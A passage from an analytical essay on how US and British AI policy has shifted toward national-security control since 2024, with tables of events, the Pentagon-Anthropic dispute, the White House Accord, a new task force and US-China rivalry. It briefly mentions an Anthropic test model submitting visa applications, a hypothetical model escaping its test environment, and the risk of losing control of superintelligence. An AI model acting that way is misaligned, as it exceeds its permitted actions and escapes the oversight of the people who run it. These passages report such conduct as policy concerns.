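| Customers | Lists, identity checks, approval of sales, state distribution | Licences for all foreign users of two Anthropic models, for 18 days in June |
| Deployment | Reports on use, licences, bans | A request that led OpenAI to limit one release |
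| Computing power | Reports, export controls, caps, state ownership | Export controls on chips |
| Joint work | Contracts, partnerships, a single national agency | Defence contracts and an Energy Department partnership with Anthropic |
| Shares | Minority stake, veto, majority, full purchase | Stakes in chipmakers, but only talks about frontier developers |

So far this looks more like Convergence Analysis's forecast than a Manhattan Project, though the government didn't move steadily from mild measures to severe ones. It demanded the Anthropic licences before any federal law required the company even to list its main customers, and then dropped the demand.

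Cheng and Katzke also expected national security to drive the process, but Trump spoke mostly about money when he discussed the government owning part of the AI companies. He raised the idea of a public share in June, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). Under one proposal, OpenAI would donate shares to a public wealth fund, while Anthropic stayed out. *'It would make 'em rich'* (Hale, 2026) describes Trump's aim as making the American people rich. In July, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) covered talks about a 5 per cent government stake in OpenAI.

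The administration has been much less hesitant elsewhere. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* takes its count from the Cato Institute. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 announced deals worth around $30 billion, including 14 in semiconductors and nine in quantum computing. The most important for AI is the stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Congress did not vote on the stake, which Trump announced in August 2025, days after calling for Intel's chief executive to resign. Trump says he suggested it and the chief executive agreed.

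In November 2026 Trump said he had also thought about a stake in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers depend on. "It's probably not too late," he told the New York Post, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. He told CNBC he was worried about legal problems such as insider trading. The government already takes a share of the proceeds from some Nvidia sales to China, under a January 2026 licensing rule. Democrats in the new Congress are likely to investigate the government's stakes.

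Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) uses "nationalize" for government stakes like these. Nationalization has begun in the chip industry by that standard, though it is still far from meeting Manifold's stricter one. A probability of "nationalization" therefore means little unless the forecaster defines the term.

These events also affect the reasoning behind the workshop's 34 per cent estimate. Four participants had expected the government to leave AI development to private companies, partly because of its free-market principles. That reason is weaker now that a Republican administration has bought stakes in about forty companies. Four participants also argued that AIR-10 might arrive before a slow government could organize a project, and this argument has become stronger as AI has improved. It is hard to say which change matters more.

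Neither a merger of the frontier labs nor a state-run AGI project seems to be publicly known. In September the companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) described him in early December as encouraging "self-policing". Security officials had gained influence, most visibly through the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force under the Director of National Intelligence. But setting up an AI task force is a much smaller step than starting a project that trains its own models.

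### Whether anyone would notice a secret project

If the government built a frontier lab from nothing, outsiders would probably notice. It would need a vast data centre, a great deal of electricity and hundreds of researchers, whose colleagues would notice they had left. But the workshop thought a government lab was one of the less likely forms. A consortium or a single contractor accounted for 23 of the 34 percentage points, and either could use existing data centres. The staff would work in the same offices. A classified contract would give officials the right to stop the training and take a copy of the model, and outsiders might mistake the interruption for an ordinary product delay.

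The lack of news about a secret project is more reassuring if such a project would probably have leaked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was a 10 per cent chance that one existed. The lack of news would lower that to about 2 per cent if a project had an 80 per cent chance of leaking by now, but only to about 8 per cent if it had a 20 per cent chance.

Forecasting questions are a poor way to estimate the chance of a secret project. Manifold settles its detailed question from public documents and reputable news reports, and resolves it as "no" if the facts are still unclear after 30 days. Traders who expected a well-hidden project should therefore bet against nationalization, which would make a takeover look less likely than they believed. Aschenbrenner's prediction will be hard to check for the same reason. If 2028 ends with no announcement, most people will reasonably conclude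 that he was wrong, even though a project could exist under a contract that only a few officials and executives had seen.

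## How far security agencies have moved into AI policy in the US and Britain since 2024

Most of what the American and British governments have done about AI since 2024 is on the public record, although a well-hidden AGI project could escape notice. We can check that record for the four signs of securitization: threat framing, transfer of responsibility, emergency or security powers, and secrecy. In the table, "partly" means a sign is weak or mixed, and "proposed" means only that somebody recommended a measure.

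| Date | Event | Threat framing | Transfer of responsibility | Security powers | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | US National Security Memorandum on AI | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Nov 2024 | A US commission's call for an AGI project | Yes | Proposed | Proposed | No |
| Nov 2024 | Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Jan 2025 | US export rule on chips and model weights | Yes | No | Yes | No |
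| Feb 2025 | Renaming of the UK institute | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| June 2025 | Renaming of the US institute | Partly | No | No | No |
| July 2025 | US AI Action Plan | Yes | No | Proposed | No |
| July 2025 | Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Nov 2025 | Genesis Mission, an AI-for-science programme | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| Feb 2026 | The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
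| 29 Sept 2026 | White House Accord with six companies | Partly | No | No | No |
| 29 Sept 2026 | Executive Order 14434 on terminology | No | No | No | No |
| Oct 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| 5 Nov 2026 | Justice Department task force | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3 Dec 2026 | White House meeting on the Accord | No | Partly | No | No |

Threat framing appears in most rows, as expected, since politicians lose nothing by using it. Security powers and clear transfers of responsibility are much rarer, and no row has all four signs. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic was another use of security powers.

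### Washington, from October 2024 to the end of 2025

President Biden signed the first important document, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), three months before he left office. He warned in it that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors" if the government didn't move quickly to use AI for national security. He also divided up the work of testing frontier models.

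The US AI Safety Institute, the civilian body later renamed CAISI, became AI developers' main contact in government. It would lead voluntary, unclassified tests of whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, or act harmfully on their own. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, had 120 days to develop classified tests for cyberattack risks, and the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear warheads had the same deadline for nuclear and radiological risks. Agencies had to share their results with the institute within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

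This was only a partial transfer of responsibility, because the security agencies took on new work without taking any from the institute. Biden also asked the institute to look at privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression, which spy agencies don't usually deal with. But the institute's annual report was to reach the president through his national security adviser. The memorandum also has a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell what else Biden ordered. The security agencies had no power over developers, since a company could refuse every test.

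Biden wanted the intelligence agencies to protect the AI industry as well as test its products. He told them to review their priorities so they would notice foreign threats to AI companies, and to find the points where an enemy could disrupt the chip supply. Belfield and Aschenbrenner had both said earlier in the year that companies would need this kind of help. Such help brings intelligence officers into contact with the labs but gives them no say over what the labs build.

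A month later, on 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published the nearest thing to an official proposal for Aschenbrenner's project. The first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI, MeriTalk reported. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project its highest priority rating, which is based on Title I of the Defense Production Act.

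The proposal combined a threat, a large role for the Defense Department and a security power. In securitization theory, though, it was only a securitizing move, because its audience, Congress, didn't adopt it. Two of the commissioners discussed the idea with Axios (2025) the following February. Axios observed that both parties were keen to outcompete China, while neither the new administration nor Congress intended to regulate AI much. That mood favors spending money on AI over taking it away from the companies.

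The Biden administration used a security power in January 2025, a week before it left office, when it issued what is usually called the diffusion rule. The rule limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy and, for the first time, controlled the export of model weights (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). The weight controls covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's 2023 order.

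The rule had generous exceptions for open-weight models and for any closed model weaker than the best open one. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could also send their own models' weights abroad without a licence, unless the destination was under an arms embargo. The whole rule was public, including the threshold, and it applied to every company. This shows that the government can use a national-security law fairly openly, although it issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before officials have considered public comments.

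The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before most companies had to comply. Officials said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and insulted dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. They told staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement.

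A year later, the diffusion rule was still legally in effect because Commerce had taken none of the formal steps to rescind it, according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, the audit office that works for Congress. GAO also decided that Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress. Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked for the decision, according to the law firm Pillsbury, which warned exporters that the government has five years to bring a case under the export statute.

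This is the clearest example in the record of a security control being relaxed, and it counts against the idea that such controls only grow. It is less reassuring about accountability, because a department that can suspend a published rule by press release has a great deal of discretion, whether it is loosening controls or tightening them. GAO issued its decision on 12 May 2026, a month before Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The old rule could hardly have served the letter's purpose, since it covered sending weights abroad, not letting foreigners use a model, and it exempted most of what American companies do.

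### Renaming the American institute

Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that AI systems would remain "secure to our national security standards". Carvao (2025) found this somewhat contradictory, since Lutnick wanted companies to meet security standards but not be limited by them.

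CAISI kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its unclassified tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. It also stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian body that mostly writes technical standards. Its new list of tasks omits Biden's request for tests of privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Instead, CAISI is to look for back doors in adversaries' AI systems, measure how far ahead America is, and resist "burdensome" regulation by other governments.

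Lutnick named the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies among CAISI's partners, but Biden had already told the institute to work with the National Security Agency. The renaming narrowed the institute's civilian concerns and gave it a role in competition with China, while keeping its security tests. It did not hand the institute's work to a security agency or give the institute any power over companies.

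Some people welcomed the new emphasis on security because they thought it would make AI regulation easier to pass. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, argued in *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps*, published in The Regulatory Review, that "AI security" had become the dominant way of talking about AI rules. He thinks lawmakers should concentrate on things AI makes newly possible, such as helping an untrained person design a bioweapon, and let ordinary law handle uses like appointment-scheduling chatbots. He expects such rules to attract more support than rules about bias or misinformation because Republicans and Democrats both care about national security.

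Frazier wants Congress to require security tests for AI systems that act on their own and to supervise access to AI tools for biological design. These would be ordinary laws, so by the Copenhagen School's definition he isn't asking for securitization, even though he talks about threats throughout. He also wants a classified database of possible AI-designed germs and a classified programme for sharing intelligence with companies that run power stations and similar infrastructure. A civilian law written this way would reach Congress more easily but would hide some of what officials do under it from the public.

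### Plans, contracts and the Genesis Mission

The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. Most of its roughly ninety recommendations would help the industry, for example by speeding up permits for data centres, removing regulations and selling American AI abroad. Some are for the security agencies, including one for the Pentagon to make agreements with cloud-computing companies that would give it priority use of their machines in a national emergency. Officials would obtain this emergency power by contract in peacetime, so they would not have to argue about the Defense Production Act during a war.

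In the same month the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, after a similar one with OpenAI in June. These were small sums for companies of that size. Armed forces usually keep the details of how they use a model secret, as they do with nearly everything they buy. The contracts matter mainly because the Pentagon could withdraw them.

Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He compared it in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project, in almost the same words the commission had used a year earlier. But the programme is meant to speed up research on subjects such as fusion, new materials and biotechnology, by connecting the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data and using AI on them. AI companies take part by agreement and keep their own models. Some of the data is classified and the staff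 need vetting, but the order gave the government no control over frontier development, so the comparison to the Manhattan Project is not evidence of a government takeover.

### Britain

British ministers made similar changes at about the same time, with less argument. In November 2024 Pat McFadden, a senior cabinet minister, announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research at a NATO conference on cyber defence, where he warned about Russian cyberattacks. The government initially provided about £8 million. The laboratory's partners include GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), the defence ministry's science laboratory, the AI Safety Institute, and universities. They study how enemies might attack AI systems and how they might use AI to attack other targets.

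The new laboratory gave intelligence and defence bodies a formal role in AI research, but not in regulating AI companies. It cannot order a developer to do anything. Given the subject, some of its findings will presumably stay secret.

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. The institute would set up a team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study criminal uses of AI, and would work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the new security laboratory. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international declaration on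 AI.

Kyle chose to make the announcement at a meeting of generals and defence ministers, which in a way framed AI as a threat. The institute stayed under the science department, however, and Parliament gave it no new powers. It is also hard to say that the security agencies moved in after 2024, because they had been involved from the beginning. When the government set up the taskforce that later became the institute, in 2023, the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser joined its advisory board.

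There is no dispute in the British record like the Pentagon's with Anthropic. British officials may be more restrained, but they also have less to fight over. Google DeepMind, the only frontier developer headquartered in Britain, belongs to an American company. The British government also depends on foreign firms to let it test their models, which gives it good reason to avoid antagonizing them.

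### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most forceful episode in the record began as a contract dispute. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, including on classified networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. By early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they had no plans for either prohibited use, but that a supplier should not be able to overrule the armed forces about what is lawful.

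In late February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree, and threatened otherwise to compel it under the Defense Production Act or declare it a supply-chain risk. Amodei refused and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the Act is for products the country needs and the designation is for products too dangerous to use. Hegseth chose the designation, and Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

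Anthropic sued in two courts in March, because the government had relied on two different procurement laws. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked Trump's instruction and one form of the designation. She thought the government had probably been punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other form of the designation while it considered the case. After those rulings, the Pentagon could still keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but other agencies could go on buying Claude. Neither ruling settled whether the designation was lawful.

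This was plainly a use of security powers, and an odd one for a law about sabotage by adversaries. But it didn't transfer responsibility from a civilian agency to Hegseth, because no civilian agency had been deciding which military uses of AI were acceptable. The dispute was also less secret than the law allows, because the two sides argued on social media and in open court, and a judge was able to examine what the officials had said.

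The designation goes further than ending a contract, because it also affects other contractors. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act went further still, although he didn't carry it out. If he had only ended the contract, the Pentagon's defenders would be right to call it an ordinary change of supplier.

The dispute only partly supports the lesser-evil argument. It does support the claim that a government without suitable civilian law will use whatever security powers are available. But the civilian regulator that most advocates want would test models for dangerous abilities, and the dispute arose because the Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on its own conduct, not because of Claude's abilities. Hegseth would have had the same complaint even if an agency like the one Amodei later proposed had approved every version of Claude.

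### The Accord and the order about names

By September Anthropic was on good enough terms with Trump to join the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. He signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI) and Nvidia. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes four layers of control that the signatories agreed to.

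1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use, and prevent them from breaking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the same things independently.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

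The industry accord closely resembles the system of internal controls, auditors and audit committees that American public companies use for their accounts. No intelligence agency inspects anything, and no official can stop a release. The signatories say that every company training frontier models should take the same steps, and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. On the day the White House unveiled the accord, Vice President JD Vance stressed that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

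Also on 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning. The order places no duties on private companies and has no penalties. On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House regards people who keep using the old term as "THE ENEMY".

The order required the president's science adviser to send him a draft law defining "super intelligence" within 60 days. Many American laws rely on the present definition of AI, so if Congress adopted a wider or narrower one, those laws would cover a different range of products. Trump did not have to publish the draft, but Congress would have to debate the proposal in public. The order shows none of the four signs, unless the draft's possible secrecy counts as one.

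### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force on AI. The other leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), they report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and are supposed to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies.

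This is the clearest transfer of responsibility since 2024. Until the spring, David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the leading White House official on AI. Now the head of the intelligence agencies coordinates AI policy for the whole government. None of the four leaders is from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI and issues export licences.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). That period ends around 12 February 2027. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three kinds of risk: cyberattacks and damage to critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". Sacks, a well-known critic of AI alarm, still co-chairs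 that council and will help write the report, which will be the government's main assessment of AI risk.

Clayton and his colleagues were much sterner in a message to AI companies that week, warning that late notification of incidents and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The first case before them involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the White House said no new laws or rules were discussed at the meeting, so it isn't clear what would happen to a company that reported an incident late.

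Stan also describes how the leaders divided the work. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, run a group on the Accord. Michael is building a system through which AI companies will give the government early warning of break-ins, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards), which is probably the task force's most important work. Under Biden's 2023 order, companies reported to the Commerce Department. Michael is a defence official who argued the Pentagon's case against Anthropic in February, and companies will no doubt consider that when deciding how much to tell him.

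The Justice Department set up a task force on 5 November. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it is supposed to protect American AI from foreign states, international criminal gangs and fraudsters, in partnership with Clayton. The task force is described in terms of threats, but the department has always prosecuted spies and fraudsters, and it has to prove its cases in court. The task force has changed who is in charge less than any of the other new bodies have.

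On 3 December members of Clayton's task force met the six companies again and set dates. CNA (2026) lists them:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms its internal team, hires an outside auditor and announces how it will introduce the controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, minimum standards for the controls are in place, and the companies aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

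These deadlines let outsiders check what had been a vague promise, if the companies publish the results. At the same meeting, officials repeated their assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". A government trying to frighten people into accepting emergency powers would not have said that. It might instead have used the discoveries to alarm people, since codes protect bank accounts and military secrets.

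### How much of this is branding

A sceptic could say that most of the changes so far are in name only. Two institutes have new names but largely the same staff and methods. The Accord is voluntary, the executive order is about a word, and the task force had no new rules to announce. Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator, during Trump's first term, is better known in finance than in espionage. That may be why he seems comfortable with auditors and board committees. Ferguson's agency deals with consumer protection and competition, and Kupor used to be a partner in Marc Andreessen's investment firm. The Action Plan, the Genesis Mission and the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule all show that the administration wants American AI companies to grow.

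This reading explains why officials set the diffusion rule aside and why tests remained voluntary through two name changes. It also fits Trump's habit of treating AI mainly as a source of national wealth.

An administration that promotes an industry may still want to control it. Governments have often done both with arms manufacturers. A wish to promote the AI industry doesn't explain the dispute with Anthropic, where the government tried to punish a leading American company for refusing its terms, or why an intelligence director should chair a body whose subjects include consumers and churches. If Trump had wanted only a friendly forum for industry, he could have asked the Commerce Department to run it.

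Arnold & Porter's lawyers also warn that voluntary promises can become binding in several ways. A company that breaks a public commitment may face a lawsuit for deceiving customers or a Securities and Exchange Commission action for misleading investors. Government buyers can write the commitments into contracts, and courts may come to treat them as the standard of care. Most of these would strengthen civilian oversight, because a company could defend itself in court against published claims. Ferguson's commission might bring a deception suit, for example. The effect of contracts is less clear, because the Pentagon could require its contractors to follow the Accord and judge their compliance itself.

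The direction of change depends more on who receives the information than on what the new bodies are called. Suppose a lab tells Michael's reporting system that a model has escaped its test environment. If the report also reaches CAISI and a congressional committee, and a court can review whatever the government orders next, the system could become the start of ordinary oversight, even though a defence official built it. If only defence and intelligence officials see the report, and they respond with a private instruction to the company, it would be the first case in this record to combine a transfer of responsibility with a secret order.

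## Does rivalry with China override domestic rules?

An American regulator can test an American model and make its developer fix it, but it has no authority over a lab in Beijing. If fear of China pushes the US government towards taking control of AI, no domestic regulator can remove that fear. Critics can add that a rule that seems to slow American companies would deepen the fear and bring emergency control sooner. In the earlier inequality, the first claim makes p and q equal, and the second makes q larger than p. Neither claim is a strong objection to the case for accountability.

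### From race talk to emergency powers

Talk of an AI race with China becomes securitization if an audience such as Congress accepts that the country must not lose the race, and then allows exceptional measures. Both the talk and its acceptance are well documented. A Republican congressman told a House hearing in 2025, "We are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." Democrats have used the same idea to argue for rules. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that the Chinese Communist Party could "leap ahead" and set the rules for AI.

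The measures that followed, however, mostly reduced the government's role. Trump repealed Biden's AI order as a threat to American leadership, and the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which never became law. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief behind this bargain, that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. This is an odd kind of securitization, because the threat to the nation is used to justify the state doing less.

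Aschenbrenner and the congressional commission that proposed a "Manhattan Project-like program" also argued from the race with China, but they reached the opposite conclusion. Which conclusion officials prefer probably depends on whether they think private companies are winning and can keep their secrets. The theft of a model could quickly change their minds, much as Soviet espionage led Congress to write stricter controls into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Talk of a race makes drastic measures easier to accept, but it doesn't determine which measures a government will choose.

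### What the companies told the White House

Abiri, who teaches at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, reviewed speeches, congressional hearings, Chinese official statements and the comments that AI companies sent the White House in 2025 before it wrote its AI Action Plan. The companies used security language throughout their comments. OpenAI described the Chinese Communist Party as "determined to overtake us by 2030" and warned that state AI laws could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, saying this would protect both national security and innovation.

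In its comments, Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment and warned that a shortage of electricity might drive American developers abroad. But it also wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which would mean more government capacity.

The argument that domestic regulation would help China is older than the current AI boom. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for his 2018 Senate testimony included the point that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. A company that would oppose a rule anyway has an obvious reason to mention China, so its warnings are weak evidence that the rule would help China.

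The companies were also inviting security agencies to work with them. OpenAI, for example, wanted the government to share classified intelligence about threats. Such help may be necessary, but a company that avoids a public regulator by offering security officials a private partnership enters a relationship with no published criteria and no appeal. The race argument could therefore make security control more likely, even while the companies use it to keep the government out.

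### Whether deregulation buys security

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the countries are rivals and asks whether deregulating would make either of them safer. He rejects the three assumptions he thinks the case for deregulation needs: that a technical lead lasts, that rules slow innovation a great deal, and that moving faster without safeguards improves national security overall.

On the first point, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. If a lead disappears that fast, it isn't worth giving up lasting safeguards for. Aschenbrenner would reply that a few months might be enough to decide a war, and comparing test scores can't settle that.

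Abiri argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can attract investment, but he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation is about environmental rules. Car makers had years to adapt to emissions standards, while an AI developer may have months.

His third and most persuasive point is that when each country drops its safeguards because it fears the other, both become more exposed, which explains his title. An engineered virus would spread to both countries whichever one's model helped design it, and terrorists can use an unsafe model from either. He expects deregulation to worsen cyberattacks and mass disinformation first, then to put biological weapons within reach of more people, and eventually to leave governments unable to control artificial general intelligence.

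How much a rule slows a country's AI development depends a lot on which stage it delays. Suppose a developer produces a new model every six months, and a regulator requires a month of testing before release. If the developer can train the next model during the tests, each release comes a month late, but the delay doesn't grow. If the developer instead needs a month-long review before starting each training run, each model takes seven months, and the developer completes about five models in three years instead of six.

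Other American measures may slow China by much more than this. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences intended to limit Chinese companies' access to large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, expects the usual six months between its major releases to become twelve or more if it loses that access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Over three years, it would then release at most three major models instead of six.

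The same sources attribute part of the Chinese delays to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation, and blamed developers including Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI. Moonshot has denied that its latest model owes its performance to distillation. If the sources are right, a domestic rule requiring such safeguards would put some burden on American companies but still widen their lead.

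### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also show why racing is a mistake. These are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states act rationally to survive. Katzke also co-wrote the "soft nationalization" forecast.

If both are true, a country about to lose the race has good reason to attack before it does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Katzke and Futerman add that even without a war, the racers may lose control of the system they build, and the race may undermine liberal democracy. A government rushing to build such a powerful weapon would find it hard to tolerate checks on its decisions.

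They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it fears the other will. In this example with invented numbers, a higher number is better for the country choosing.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
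|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Let t be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 4t on average, and racing is worth 3t + (1 − t), or 2t + 1, so holding back is better when t is above 0.5. If racing while the rival holds back were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be worth 4t + 1 on average, which is always more than 4t, and the country would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

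The conclusion depends on how good it would be to win. Officials who expect to control whatever they build, and who don't expect China to attack first, will put the value of winning nearer 5. A president who dismisses the dangers, as Trump did in September, would not hold back however much he trusted China. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, but countries act on what their leaders believe their interests to be.

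Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in a 2018 paper that talk of an AI race could encourage developers to neglect safety and make conflict more likely. If American officials keep announcing that they must win, Chinese officials would have little reason to expect the United States to hold back.

Chinese officials can read a published American rule that limits dangerous training runs, and it gives them some evidence of restraint, whereas a secret military project gives them reason to expect the worst. This argument for civilian oversight holds even if rivalry is the main danger. It is weaker for transparency laws like California's, which don't stop companies from racing.

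### China's rules

China has had binding rules on generative AI since August 2023, though opponents of regulation often talk as if only one of the two countries would be restricting itself. Companies in China must file their algorithms with the authorities, undergo security assessments and keep to "core socialist values". Since July 2026, China has also had rules on human-like AI services.

Competition did influence the 2023 rules. An early draft would have required every service to get a licence first and set an accuracy standard no model could meet. The government dropped both, and Reuters called the final version "far less onerous". Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor whom Abiri cites, thinks China is lenient towards its AI companies partly to give them an advantage over foreign ones. Abiri cautions that Beijing's internal debates are hidden, so outsiders have to infer its motives from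 public statements and successive drafts.

China and the United States have both regulated AI while competing with each other. California, for example, passed SB 53 in 2025 while U.S. senators were holding hearings about beating China. Rivalry weakened some rules and stopped others in both countries, but it didn't end regulation in either.

China is much weaker evidence on whether regulation prevents security control. Its rules aren't civilian oversight in the sense used here, because they are partly meant for political control, and independent courts and legislators can't examine how officials apply them. The party also has so much influence over Chinese companies that it may never need a dramatic takeover, so if none happens, the 2023 rules will be at most a small part of the reason.

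Each government also has reasons to see the other's companies as arms of the state. In its comments to the White House, OpenAI referred to "CCP-built" AI, as if the party itself had built it. At the UN in 2023, China's ambassador accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and obstructing other countries' development. Since then, American labs have signed defence contracts and put their models on classified networks. Beijing must see this much as Washington sees Chinese companies' ties to the party. More security control on one side could therefore lead to more on the other.

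### The US–China dialogue

If fear of China drives security control, an agreement with China might reduce that control. In September 2026 the two governments began regular talks about AI. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. He did so at a meeting in Manhattan on 20 September, where chip export controls were not up for discussion. Within a week, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both sides announced a dialogue and a channel for such warnings.

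The two governments describe the talks slightly differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House announcing a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announcing a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed on Trump's term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry treats the talks as part of the two countries' trade consultations. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, lead the talks, so for now neither side has put military or intelligence officials in charge.

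On 10 November, Bessent said he hoped to use the next round of talks to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the talks "a work in progress" and said there was nothing to announce (IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)).

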